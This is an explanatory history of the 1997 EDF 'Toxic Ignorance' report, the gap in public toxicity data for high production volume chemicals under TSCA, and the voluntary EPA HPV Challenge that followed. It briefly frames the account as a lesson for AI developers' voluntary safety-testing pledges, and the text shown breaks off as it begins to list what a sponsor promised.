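# The 1997 "Toxic Ignorance" report and EPA's High Production Volume Challenge, with lessons for AI developers' safety-testing pledges

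## Why widely used chemicals could be sold without toxicity data

The High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge was a voluntary Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program, begun in 1998, in which chemical companies pledged to supply basic hazard data on about 2,800 chemicals sold in large quantities in the United States. It grew out of a 1997 report in which the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, found that most such chemicals lacked even basic public toxicity data. Developers of artificial intelligence now make similar voluntary pledges to test their products for safety, and the results of the chemical program are already on record.

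Most of the chemicals for which companies pledged to supply toxicity data were already on the market when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. The Act let companies keep selling them untested unless EPA could make a case for testing each one.

### Hazard, risk and the minimum data set

Toxicity tests measure only hazard, which is the harm a substance can do. Risk also depends on exposure, meaning how much of the substance reaches people or the environment, by what route and for how long. A very toxic substance that never leaves a sealed reactor may therefore pose much less risk than a mildly toxic solvent found in every kitchen.

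Exposure data were often worse than toxicity data. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by the audit office of Congress, gives the example of 2-mercaptobenzothiazole, a chemical used mainly to make rubber. Test results suggested that it might harm fetuses. A federal survey from the early 1970s estimated that as many as 558,893 workers were exposed to it, but another from the early 1980s put the number at 2,398. EPA officials could only guess why the figures differed.

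Production volume served as a rough measure of how widely a chemical was used. In the US, a high production volume (HPV) chemical is one that companies make or import in amounts of at least one million pounds a year. *Curing the common chemical?* (2000), an article in the magazine Environmental Protection, reports that EPA listed about 75,000 chemicals in commerce. Excluding polymers (large, mostly unreactive molecules such as polyethylene) and low-volume chemicals left about 15,000 above 10,000 pounds a year, of which about 2,800 exceeded a million pounds.

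The standard for "basic data" came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy industrial countries. Around 1990 its members agreed on the Screening Information Data Set (SIDS), the minimum set of results for a first judgment of a chemical's hazards. Each property or effect that a test measures is called an endpoint. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006) sorts the SIDS endpoints into six groups.

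| Endpoint group | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Acute toxicity | Death or serious illness soon after a single dose or brief exposure |
| Chronic (repeated-dose) toxicity | Damage to organs, blood or growth in animals dosed again and again over weeks or longer |
| Developmental and reproductive toxicity | Lost fertility in the parents; death, malformation or poor growth in offspring exposed before birth |
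| Mutagenicity (genetic toxicity) | Damage to genes or chromosomes, in cell cultures and in live animals; a warning sign for cancer |
| Ecotoxicity | Harm to fish, water fleas and algae, and sometimes to life on land |
| Environmental fate | Whether light, water or microbes break the chemical down, and whether it ends up in air, water or soil |

The set also covers physical properties, such as boiling point and solubility in water, and some facts about how people use the chemical. It contains no long-term cancer study. In EDF's report *Toxic Ignorance*, Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) describe it as a starting point that lets an expert decide whether a chemical needs no further action, more tests or controls. They cite an OECD estimate that completing the set costs between $20,000 and $150,000 per chemical, depending on how much testing has already been done. That may not be prohibitive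 for a product with annual sales of a million pounds or more by weight.

### What EPA had to find before it could order a test

Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), several of whom had managed EPA programs, recall in *Toxic Substances* that before TSCA the United States had no list of the chemicals that companies made and used there. The Act required EPA to draw up an inventory, and about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. Congress declared in the Act that those who make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate data, but the operative sections did not put this into effect. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first. For chemicals already on sale, the Act set no testing requirement and no timetable for review.

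What EPA had was section 4, which allowed it to issue a test rule, a regulation ordering manufacturers to test named chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) sets out the findings the agency had to make first. Existing data had to be too thin to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and testing had to be necessary to develop the missing data. On top of that, EPA had to establish one of two grounds for concern:

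- **Risk:** the chemical may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment.
- **Exposure:** companies make or will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and either human exposure is or may be significant or substantial, or substantial quantities enter the environment or can reasonably be expected to.

Roe and colleagues call this a Catch-22, since EPA needed data to show that it needed data. On the risk ground, EPA had to offer some reason to think a chemical was toxic, which is what a first toxicity test would reveal. On the exposure ground, it needed figures on how many people were exposed to the chemical or how many pounds were released, as well as high production, and for most chemicals nobody had collected those figures. If EPA argued instead that exposure was "significant" because of its nature rather than its amount, it had to say something about the effects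 of that exposure, which again raised the question of toxicity. EPA had to go through this process for every test it wanted on every chemical.

The Act let EPA require testing without first proving that a chemical was toxic. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), a federal appeals court accepted that EPA could act on a suspicion of exposure and toxicity if the basis for it was "more-than-theoretical". Where EPA could document large releases or large numbers of exposed people, it needed no evidence of toxicity. EPA relied on this exposure ground in *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2000), a proposed test rule. But the agency had to assemble a separate evidentiary file for each chemical and, if a manufacturer sued, defend it under a standard of review that two appeals courts described as tougher than the usual one for federal agencies.

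Industry representatives told GAO that EPA could already use Section 8 of the Act to demand whatever test and exposure data companies held, then decide whether it needed a test rule. EPA officials answered that this meant writing two regulations instead of one, and that the first alone could take months or years. The industry was right that EPA had this power, but EPA could not use it to obtain studies that no one had done.

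EPA required testing for few chemicals. By May 1994 it had issued 30 test rules covering 121 chemicals, and its officials told GAO that a rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost between $68,500 and $234,000 to issue. By 2005 the total had reached 185 chemicals, and officials estimated that a rule took 2 to 10 years. In Senate testimony for GAO 30 years after TSCA became law, Stephenson (2006, *Chemical Regulation*) put the total at fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market in 1979, or about a third of one percent. Roe and colleagues counted section 4 measures of every kind and found 263 chemicals covered by 1997.

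Some of the difference comes from negotiated testing, which EPA had tried long before the HPV Challenge. Starting in 1979, it made voluntary agreements with companies to test particular chemicals. In 1984, a federal court in New York ruled that EPA could not use these agreements to avoid rulemaking on chemicals that a government committee had designated for testing. EPA replaced them in 1986 with consent agreements that it regarded as enforceable, and by 2005 it had signed consent agreements for about 60 chemicals. Testing under the consent agreements usually began within a year, but only if the manufacturer was willing to negotiate.

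### Why a firm had little reason to test unasked

Companies could have tested their chemicals without being ordered to, but the most obvious reason not to was money. GAO reported in 2005 that some single tests beyond the screening set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took more than a year. GAO was writing about new chemicals, and companies often dropped a planned chemical when its market was uncertain and EPA asked for test data. With an existing chemical, a company could skip testing and keep selling it.

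Testing could also bring regulatory trouble that a company would avoid by not testing. Section 8(e) of TSCA required companies to tell EPA immediately of any information that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical presented a substantial risk. Auer and colleagues trace the provision to a reasonable concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the finding that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers. But a company generally did not have to send EPA a study that found its chemical harmless, and it had nothing to report if it ran no study.

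Some testing still took place. EPA received more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports between 1977 and 2016, though these covered worker injuries and contaminated products as well as test results.

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) argues that the courts made matters worse. In toxic tort cases, which are lawsuits over illness from exposure to a harmful substance, the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. Someone who develops cancer decades after an exposure must produce scientific evidence that the product causes that illness, and the claim usually fails if nobody has studied the product. The manufacturer is best placed to do the study but also has the most to lose from it. A study that finds no harm does not reliably protect the company from lawsuits, and one that finds harm may give plaintiffs' lawyers the evidence they lacked.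 Wagner concludes that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance," because they face almost no penalty for not knowing and what they learn could expose them to ruinous liability.

Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Some questions are "trans-scientific", a term she takes from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, meaning that they can be stated in scientific terms but no feasible experiment can answer them. For instance, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would need three million dosed animals and another three million for comparison. Other uncertainties are preventable, and persist only because nobody has paid for an ordinary test. Wagner says courts failed to distinguish the two and put the burden of both on the injured person. Nearly all the gaps in a SIDS data set are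 preventable.

It is unclear how much of the missing testing liability explains. Wagner limits the claim to latent harms, since an injury that appears at once, or a rare disease with a single known cause, is much easier to trace to a product. This is consistent with EDF's 1997 sample, in which over 90% of chemicals had acute tests and fewer than half had chronic tests. But chronic tests are also slower and more expensive, so cost alone would produce much the same pattern. Wagner acknowledged that some commentators thought the law encouraged safety research, and that nobody had measured how liability rules affected testing for latent harms. By 1994 industry had also voluntarily agreed to test 230 chemicals, more than EPA's rules then covered, which fits poorly with the liability explanation.

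Wagner (2004) extends her earlier argument from tort law to regulation, arguing that existing laws don't require firms to assess the harm they may cause, and penalize firms that do so with additional regulation. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes liability rules that would require corporations to investigate what they have chosen not to know. Applegate and Baer similarly argue that if a regulator must prove its case before it can restrict a chemical, the maker has a strong reason not to generate the proof.

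### What the National Research Council found in 1984

*Toxicity Testing Strategies to Determine Needs and Priorities* (National Research Council, 1984) is the standard early measurement of the gap. The National Toxicology Program, a federal body that selects and tests chemicals, commissioned it in 1980 to learn how much testing remained to be done. The National Research Council committees began with lists of pesticides, cosmetic ingredients, drugs, food additives and the chemicals in the TSCA inventory. Together the lists had 65,725 entries, covering roughly 53,500 distinct substances. The committees drew a stratified random sample of 675 substances and checked whether each had a prescribed minimum of toxicity information. They then picked 100 at random from those that did, and compared every study on them with reference protocols, the accepted descriptions of how to run each type of test.

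The best-known result is that 78% of the chemicals in commerce produced in amounts above one million pounds a year lacked even minimal toxicity information. That figure comes from the sample of 675. It could not have come from the 100 closely studied substances, because the committees chose those for having data.

The committees left out proprietary studies, so the 78% figure reflects only what an outsider could learn, and companies may have had test results for some of those chemicals in their files. The committees did not consider environmental effects or judge how toxic the substances were. Their high-volume class was also much larger than EPA's later HPV list, with 12,860 chemicals, according to a chart in Applegate and Baer, compared with about 2,800. The 1984 percentage is good evidence that the data gap was wide, but it is not a reliable measure of the gap for the chemicals that companies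 later pledged to test.

The closer study of the 100 substances also bears on Wagner's argument. Publicly available data would support a complete health-hazard assessment for about 18% of drugs and drug ingredients and 10% of pesticides and their ingredients, but for essentially none of the industrial chemicals. These percentages are imprecise because the subsample was small (15 drugs, 15 pesticides and 40 industrial chemicals). Makers of drugs and pesticides could also be sued, yet they tested more. The committees attributed the difference largely to intended use and regulatory history, since drugs and pesticides had the longest record of required testing. This suggests that the lack of a legal duty to test mattered more than the tort rules, though drugs also warrant more testing because people take them deliberately.

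Congress did not remove the main obstacle until June 2016, when it amended TSCA to let EPA order the tests it needs to evaluate a chemical without first making the risk or exposure finding.

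## How the missing data were counted in 1997 and 1998

When EDF began its study, the National Research Council's survey was 13 years old and covered a much larger group of chemicals than EPA's HPV list. EDF published *Toxic Ignorance* in July 1997, EPA finished its own study in April 1998, and the chemical industry's main trade association issued a third that June. All three teams searched public databases and found that most high-volume chemicals lacked basic hazard data. But they did not all count the same chemicals or tests, and their searches would have missed any unpublished data in company files.

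### How EDF scored 100 chemicals

EDF started from EPA's 1990 list of 2,971 HPV chemicals and compared it with the chemicals regulated under seven federal and four California laws covering air, drinking water, workplaces and other matters. It found 486 chemicals that were both high-volume and regulated, and chose 100 of them at random.

For each of 100 chemicals, *Toxic Ignorance* checked whether the public could find the human-health part of the Screening Information Data Set (SIDS). The report split the four groups of SIDS health tests into six categories by separating reproductive from developmental toxicity, and genetic tests in cell cultures from those in live animals. It left out ecotoxicity, environmental fate, and data on use and exposure because covering them would have tripled the work.

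They searched four electronic databases.

| Database | What it held | Period covered by EDF's search | Sample chemicals with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of Toxic Effects of Chemical Substances | Results of toxicity tests, for about 130,000 chemicals | Up to April 1996 | 100 |
| Hazardous Substances Data Bank | Expert-reviewed profiles of about 4,500 potentially hazardous chemicals | Up to April 1996 | 95 |
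| Toxline | References and abstracts in toxicology, with summaries of some studies that companies had sent to EPA | 1981 onward | 93 |
| Medline | Articles from about 3,700 biomedical journals | 1992 onward | 74 |

They searched these records for 72 kinds of toxicity test, grouped into six categories. Nine of the 72 were tests of acute toxicity, which differed in such things as the species used and the route of exposure. A chemical passed only if it had at least one test in every category, so a chemical with five categories filled failed just as one with none did.

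EDF gave credit for any relevant study without checking whether it was done well. More chemicals would have failed if EDF had counted only sound studies. The National Research Council had found in 1984 that only about a quarter of published toxicity tests met the reference protocols or satisfied its expert committees.

### What EDF found

Of the 100 chemicals, 71 failed. Only five of those 71 had ever come under an EPA testing requirement. EDF found no reproductive toxicity test for 53 chemicals, which was enough to fail them. The other 18 that failed had a reproductive test but lacked something else.

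EDF also looked for tests of effects outside its six categories. It found no cancer test for 63% of the chemicals, no test of harm to the nervous system for 67%, and no test of harm to the immune system for 86%. Breathing is probably the main way people are exposed to many of these chemicals, but only 32% had a test in which animals inhaled the chemical over a lifetime.

One possible objection was that the untested chemicals might be ones that people seldom encounter. To check this, Roe and colleagues looked separately at two groups within the sample:

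- **Reported releases:** 47 of the chemicals appeared in the 1995 Toxics Release Inventory, a national register in which factories report what they release into the environment. Of these, 51% failed.
- **Higher exposure potential:** 42 of the chemicals had a medium or high rating in an EPA screening tool. The ratings depended on how long a chemical lasts in the environment and whether it builds up in food chains, and not on measurements of anyone's exposure. Of these, 57% failed.

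Both groups are small, and each percentage could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

EDF's own numbers suggest that chemicals with a special likelihood of exposure had been tested more than others, although EDF concluded from the second result that they had not been tested to any significantly greater degree. A 57% failure rate among the 42 means 24 failures, which leaves 47 among the other 58, or 81%. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The contrast is sharper for chemicals with reported releases, of which 24 of the 47 failed, compared with 47 of the remaining 53, or 89%. This is to be expected, because a chemical is added to the register only after someone has found evidence that it is toxic. Even so, about half the chemicals that factories were known to be releasing had no complete set of health data that the public could find.

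### The check by Dow and DuPont

EDF asked Dow Chemical and DuPont, which seemed to make more of the sampled chemicals than any other company, to review its scores. EDF first identified 25 chemicals as theirs. The companies replied that production of seven had stopped or moved to another owner, and Dow said it made an eighth only under contract for another business. The companies agreed with EDF's overall score on 15 of the remaining 17.

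DuPont disagreed about one chemical because it knew of a public study that EDF had missed. EDF's search could not have found the study because the databases had no abstract of it, and EDF accepted the correction. Dow disagreed about another chemical because it held private studies of it. Dow also argued that a third chemical was so similar in structure to well-tested ones that a toxicologist could judge it without further tests, but did not dispute that the chemical failed under EDF's rule.

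The reviewers also compared scores category by category. They agreed on 99 of 108, and on 104 once EDF set aside disagreements that came from private studies or structural similarity. (Six scores for each of 17 chemicals would make 102, so the tally may include the chemical that Dow made under contract.)

The check is good evidence that EDF seldom overlooked a public study, because both companies had a motive to point out any it missed. But they had little reason to volunteer that one of their own tests was poor, so the check is weaker evidence that the studies EDF credited were sound.

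It also gives a rough idea of how much the 71% might change under other rules. DuPont's correction amounts to one error in 17 chemicals. At that rate, EDF would have wrongly failed about six of its 100 chemicals, and the correct figure for public data would be nearer 65%. If Dow's private studies and its structural argument also count, three of the 17 move from fail to pass, and the same proportion across the whole sample would leave about 53% failing. Seventeen chemicals from two very large companies are too few to support a firm estimate, and smaller companies may have had less data in their files.

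### From 100 chemicals to about 3,000

A random sample of 100 gives only an approximate figure for the 486 chemicals it came from. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, with a correction because EDF had examined more than a fifth of the group, gives:

√[(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 100) × (386 ÷ 485)] ≈ 0.040

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so probably between 63% and 79% of the 486 chemicals, or roughly 307 to 384, would have failed.

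That margin applies only to high-volume chemicals that were also regulated. EDF applied the result to all of the roughly 3,000 HPV chemicals, and its summary put the share without basic toxicity results at "nearly 75%". The sample alone cannot support this, because EDF drew none of it from the other 2,485 chemicals on the list. The failure rate for the whole list could have been anywhere from about 12%, if all of those chemicals had complete data, to about 95%, if none did.

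The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) argued that its 71% figure, which came from a sample of regulated chemicals, was probably an underestimate for the full list. Regulators are unlikely to take up a chemical that nobody has tested, so the unregulated chemicals should have had even less data. The argument is plausible, but people left it out when they repeated the number. In a 1998 press statement, *EDF Applauds Clinton Administration Initiative On Chemical Testing*, the group said that its study had documented a lack of health screening tests for 71% of HPV chemicals. In the next sentence it mentioned that the sample was of regulated chemicals, but not that applying the 71% to all HPV chemicals was an extrapolation.

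Roe and colleagues argued that their other choices also made the gap look smaller than it was. Crediting studies of any quality did have this effect. Leaving out ecotoxicity and environmental fate had a similar effect, if the comparison is with the full SIDS.

Other choices made the gaps in the data look larger. The Toxline and Medline searches covered only English-language entries, and the Medline search went back only to 1992. EDF judged that earlier years would add little, because the first two databases covered older studies. The study that DuPont supplied shows that the search missed some public data. The scoring also made the total look worse, because a chemical missing just one test counted as a failure.

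Outsiders could not have scored a further group of chemicals, because they needed to know a chemical's identity to search for it in public databases. The Environmental Defense Fund later told a court that, according to EPA, companies had claimed the identities of hundreds of HPV chemicals as confidential business information.

### EPA and the industry check the whole list

EPA avoided the sampling problem by looking up every chemical. Its *Chemical Hazard Data Availability Study* covered 2,863 organic HPV chemicals, excluding polymers. EPA searched 11 public databases for all six groups of SIDS endpoints, including ecotoxicity and environmental fate, according to its later notice, *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000). The agency found no data on any of the six groups for 43% of the chemicals, and a full set for only 7%.

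The chemicals with public data for some but not all endpoints were spread fairly evenly. A chart in EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* groups them by the number of endpoints with data, from one to five, and the five shares range from 8.1% to 13.8%. About 1,200 chemicals had no public data, 1,450 had data for some endpoints and 200 had data for all of them.

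The industry's study came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which became the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2000. Denison (2004) reports in *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge* that the consulting firm ICF Kaiser International prepared it. The study drew on 11 main data sources, some of which EPA had not searched, and EPA described the study's conclusions as similar to its own. Denison and Florini (2003) report in *Facing the Challenge* that both 1998 studies covered nearly all HPV chemicals and found that more than 90% lacked sufficient public data.

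Denison and Florini worked for EDF, so they were not neutral reporters of the industry's results. But ACC itself later told EPA that all three studies had found little SIDS-level test data in publicly searchable databases. The industry had good reason to look for data that EPA had missed, and its consultants used additional sources but still found so little. This is strong evidence that the gap in the databases was real.

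| | EDF, 1997 | EPA, April 1998 | Industry association, June 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Random sample of 100, from 486 that were both high-volume and regulated | 2,863 organic HPV chemicals | Nearly all HPV chemicals |
| Data sources | 4 databases | 11 databases | 11 main sources, some of them not in EPA's search |
| Data needed for a full set | Six categories, all on human health | Six endpoint groups, covering health, ecotoxicity and environmental fate | Health and ecological data |
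| Share with a full set | 29% | 7% | Under 10% |

### Why 29% and 7% do not conflict

EDF's 29% and EPA's 7% are compatible because they describe different sets of chemicals and different data. A chemical with complete health data but no test on fish could count as complete in EDF's study but not in EPA's. EDF's chemicals had also already drawn regulators' attention, while most of EPA's had not. If 29% of the 486 regulated chemicals had full health data, that would be about 141 chemicals, or 5% of the number that EPA looked up.

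EPA's results can also be used to test EDF's view that unregulated chemicals had less data. More than 90% of EDF's sample had at least one acute toxicity test, so fewer than 10% could have had no data at all. In EPA's study 43% had none, even though EPA had searched more databases. EDF and EPA may have differed in what they accepted as data, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The distribution in EPA's chart provides a second test of EDF's 71% figure, because it limits how many chemicals could have had complete health data. Four of EPA's six endpoint groups concern human health, so a chemical with complete health data must have had data on at least four endpoints. All six were available for 7.1% of the chemicals. Among the shares for one to five endpoints, the two largest were 13.8% and 10.3%. Even if those were the chemicals with four and five endpoints, only about 31% of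 the list could have had complete health data, and at least 69% must have lacked some of it. The true failure rate was probably higher, since many chemicals with four or five endpoints would have had ecological data in place of a health test. EDF's figure was therefore about right for the whole list, or too low, as EDF had said.

An industry scientist's count supports this. Dan Caldwell of ExxonMobil Biomedical Sciences told an industrial hygiene conference that 52% of HPV chemicals with a federal workplace exposure limit had data on all four health endpoints, according to EHS Today's *AIHce*. Across the whole list, at most 31% could have had such data, though Caldwell may have used different sources from EPA's. He cited his figure as evidence of a shortage, because nearly half of even these regulated chemicals lacked some of these data.

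### Were the data missing or only unpublished?

None of this establishes how many chemicals had never been tested. ACC made this point in April 2001 in comments on a proposed EPA rule, complaining that people "frequently misrepresented" the three studies as showing that little was known about the hazards of HPV chemicals. The comments are reproduced in Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *American Chemistry Council Identifies Serious Deficiencies in EPA's HPV Rulemaking* (2001). ACC raised several objections, some stronger than others.

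The first objection was that the studies covered only selected electronic databases. ACC said that companies had sent EPA tens of thousands of reports since 1977, and that for nearly 25 years its own research panels had given government agencies every final study report they produced. Some of those studies could have been in government files but not in the databases that EPA or EDF searched. The objection has limited force against EDF's count, because Toxline included summaries of studies that companies had submitted under TSCA. Roe and colleagues also examined an EPA database of "substantial risk" reports. They considered it too unreliable to use in the main scoring because it often misidentified chemicals and described tests poorly, but they found that including it would not have changed the number of chemicals that failed.

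ACC's second objection was that a chemical missing data on one endpoint could be counted as having no information. This is a fair criticism of anyone who took EDF's 71%, or the 93% of chemicals without a full set of data in EPA's study, to be the share of chemicals about which nothing was known. It does not affect EPA's 43%, which includes only chemicals with no data on any endpoint.

ACC's third objection was that the studies ignored other kinds of evidence, such as experience with exposed people, tests in cell cultures, and read-across, which uses data on similar chemicals. ACC was wrong about cell cultures, since genetic toxicity in cell cultures was one of EDF's six categories. It was right about read-across, and Dow had made the same point about one of its own chemicals in 1997. How much read-across would have narrowed the gap depends on how often such comparisons are sound, and nobody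 had assessed that for the whole list.

ACC accepted that public databases could not give a clear picture of a chemical's hazards, and it said that screening information on HPV chemicals should be public.

People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a campaign group, questioned the studies for a different reason. If the studies overestimated how much data was missing, companies would repeat animal tests to obtain results that somebody already had. EPA's *Response to Public Comments* (2005) summarizes PETA's comments raising this concern. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012) were also cautious about the size of the gap, writing in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* of a "perceived gap" in hazard information.

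EDF had anticipated this objection. Roe and colleagues wrote in 1997 that companies undoubtedly held private test results, but that these had "no real value" for assuring the public that a chemical was safe. People who cannot see a study don't know whether it was done well, or whether the company kept it private because the result was bad. Relying on such studies meant taking chemical safety on faith, which in EDF's view was the opposite of what Congress had intended.

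This is a good answer to the question of whether the public had grounds for confidence, but unpublished studies could still have improved safety. A company that learns from a private test that its solvent harms fetuses can warn customers or change how its workers handle it, which it could not do without the test. These steps may protect people who never see the result.

The distinction also affects what to do next. If a study exists, the company only has to release it, which is quick and cheap and uses no animals. Otherwise, someone has to pay for a new test or justify an estimate from similar chemicals.

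EDF and EPA both at times blurred the distinction between tests that had not been done and tests that could not be found. EDF wrote carefully in its summary that test results "cannot be found in the public record", but in its chapter of results it stated that reproductive toxicity tests "have not been conducted" on 53% of the chemicals. EDF could know only that it had found none. EPA wrote that most HPV chemicals "may never have been tested" for most or any of the SIDS endpoints, then acknowledged a few paragraphs later that more data might exist. In its guidance on searching for studies, EPA told companies that they might have proprietary data or know of sources that nobody else had.

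By 2005, EPA agreed with ACC that the databases did not give access to all existing data. It expected companies to submit in-house results, since handing over an old study costs less than repeating it. It also said it had looked at what was available for each chemical when deciding which tests to order under its new rule, and had not relied on the general studies.

By then there was direct evidence that many of the data had been unpublished. According to EPA, 59% of the existing studies that companies submitted to the HPV Challenge had not been public when it began. But some chemicals had many studies and others had none, so we can't tell from that percentage how many of the roughly 1,200 chemicals for which EPA's search found no data had test results in a company's files.

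## How companies were brought to pledge, and what they promised

Companies were best placed to release old studies and pay for new ones, and EDF approached them as soon as it had published its count. On July 29, 1997, its executive director, Fred Krupp, wrote to the chief executives of the 100 largest US chemical manufacturers and asked each company to complete basic health screening tests on its own high-volume chemicals by January 1, 2000. Krupp argued that twenty years of laws, regulations and voluntary efforts had achieved so little that a commitment with a deadline from each company was "the only reasonable course left".

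### From a letter to a national program

Eighty companies replied, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997). A large majority agreed that the public needed more testing and disclosure, but only eleven accepted responsibility for testing their own chemicals. Six expressly refused, saying existing efforts were good enough. On December 3, EDF named the eleven and the six in advertisements in USA Today under the headline "Santa Isn't The Only One Making Two Lists". The other 63 were on neither list, so a company could avoid bad publicity without promising to test, as long as it replied and did not expressly refuse.

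On April 21, 1998, the day before Earth Day, Vice President Al Gore called on industry to supply the missing data. The same day, the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association voted to raise the US industry's pace of testing from 25 chemicals a year to 100, through the OECD's international program. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, Krupp replied that even this would take almost two decades. Dividing 2,800 chemicals by 100 a year gives a longer estimate of 28 years.

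After its own study in June confirmed the gap, the Chemical Manufacturers Association began meeting with EPA, EDF and other trade groups. On October 9, Gore, EPA administrator Carol Browner, Krupp and the association's president, Fred Webber, announced a framework for the HPV Challenge at Boston's airport. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, also joined. EPA sent invitations to the chief executives of more than 900 companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had fewer than 200 members, so the program still needed hundreds of companies from outside it to join.

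### Why each side agreed

EPA wanted data that it could not easily require companies to provide. GAO describes the voluntary program as a way to get more data despite the cost and delay of ordering tests.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) wanted the data sooner. In its *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, EDF attorney David Roe said the program was faster and more comprehensive "than what anyone's lawyers could have forced". EPA's record with test rules supports Roe, but EDF's estimates of the time saved varied. In October 1998 it estimated that testing under earlier commitments would have taken about 50 years, and a few months later it said 40.

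The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *CMA, EPA, EDF Unveil Voluntary Framework For Speeding Up Testing* (1998) shows that the industry wanted to keep sharing the work with companies abroad, to test chemicals in families instead of one by one, and to have enough time to form consortia. The association also presented the pledge as part of Responsible Care, a code of conduct its members had to accept.

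*Making Commitments*, EPA's appeal to companies, listed the advantages of volunteering over waiting for a test rule. A company that volunteered could propose categories of similar chemicals, arrange a more flexible schedule, and avoid the export notices that TSCA requires for chemicals under a test rule. These advantages mattered only to a company that expected EPA to order the tests otherwise.

EPA (1999) made that threat explicit that February. It would leave a chemical out of its proposed test rule if a company sponsored it by March 15, and out of the final rule if a company did so by December 1. The rest "will be subject to testing under the Final Test Rule", which EPA expected to publish by the end of the year. The timetable was ambitious, given how slowly EPA had issued earlier test rules. EPA did not propose the first rule until December 2000, and it covered only 37 chemicals. By then,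 EPA was planning rules for only "a portion" of the unsponsored chemicals.

### The 1999 agreement on animal testing

Animal protection groups had no part in designing the program. PETA says officials in EPA's toxics office stonewalled when it suggested replacing some of the animal tests. PETA then took its case to the public and, among other tactics, sent a man in a rabbit suit to follow Gore, according to its *Animal Welfare Agreement*. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the program in June 1999.

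Companies were also worried about unnecessary tests. At their suggestion, EPA announced in July that it would allow 90 days for comment on each test plan before testing began (The Rose Sheet, *EPA Initiates Comment Period For High-Volume Chemical Tests*, 1999). Anyone who knew of an overlooked study could point it out during that time. Kathleen Roberts of the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned of a bottleneck if EPA was slow to respond, and wanted companies to be free to start testing a few days after the period ended, even if EPA had not commented.

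On October 14, 1999, EPA wrote to all the participants asking them to observe ten principles, reproduced in EPA's *Letters to Manufacturers/Importers* (1999). Some told companies to do what the program already encouraged, such as using existing data and grouping similar chemicals. Others changed the terms:

- The comment period became 120 days.
- Companies were not to test effects on land organisms, and generally not to run new skin tests. EPA encouraged them to use cell cultures or bacteria for genetic toxicity.
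- Animal tests on single chemicals had to wait until November 2001, in case validated alternatives became available. Chemicals in a category did not have to wait.
- Testing of closed-system intermediates had to wait until 2003. These are chemicals that a company makes and uses up inside sealed equipment, so few people are exposed to them. Companies were not to run reproductive or longer repeated-dose tests on them at all.

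The two-year delay to the start of testing applied only to single chemicals, though Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported it without that limit. The deadline for finishing did not move, so a company with a single chemical would have about three years for any animal tests, and the maker of an intermediate would have two at most.

The letter also reduced a legal risk of releasing old studies. A company that submitted evidence of a substantial risk years late could be admitting that it had broken TSCA's reporting rule. EPA agreed to treat information in dozens of listed databases as already known to it, and to limit companies' liability for other existing data on chemicals in the program.

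Federal health agencies committed at least $4.5 million over two years to developing tests that did not use animals. EPA added $250,000 and said it would seek a similar amount for the following year.

PETA agreed to end its campaign against Gore. PETA estimated, in a message published in Animal Rights Online's *Great News From PETA* (1999), that the agreement would spare as many as 800,000 of the 1.3 million animals the original program might have used. Companies eventually used about 127,000, according to PETA's *Millions Saved From Cruel Chemical Tests*. Martin Stephens of the Humane Society of the United States welcomed the changes but said EPA should have involved the public from the start.

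The dispute continued after the agreement. In December 1999, PETA and four other groups petitioned EPA for rules requiring companies to hand over existing studies. EPA refused, according to *Environmental Protection*. PETA later complained that EPA had failed to carry out several of the agreed provisions.

### How many companies signed

| Date | Companies | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 (EDF's request) | 11 | Their own high-volume chemicals |
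| First round of the HPV Challenge, to March 15, 1999 | Over 190 | Over 1,100 |
| Late July 1999 | No figure | 1,153 |
| September 21, 1999 | No figure | 1,175 |
| After sign-up closed on December 1, 1999 | Over 400 | Over 2,000 |
| November 9, 2000 | 469 | 2,155 |

The first-round figures come from the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, and the September figure from The Rose Sheet's *HPV Challenge*. The total after sign-up closed comes from the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry Commits To Screen 2,000 High-Volume Chemicals For Hazards*, a joint announcement with the industry association.

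Sponsors added only 22 chemicals between late July and September 21, then more than 800 by the close. The dates alone do not show how much of this rush came from the threat of a test rule. Companies may have feared the rule, because December 1 was the last date on which they could be sure of keeping a chemical out of it. But EPA's October letter had also just made participation less risky and probably cheaper, and companies may have left the paperwork until the deadline.

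The 2,155 chemicals were about 77% of the 2,800 on the list. The 2,155 included provisional commitments, which lacked a required detail such as the name of a technical contact. EPA had told companies, however, that a chemical would not qualify as sponsored if any required detail was missing.

### What a sponsor promised

A sponsor was a company or consortium that pledged to supply the data set for a chemical. It took on four steps, which EPA set out in full in December 2000:

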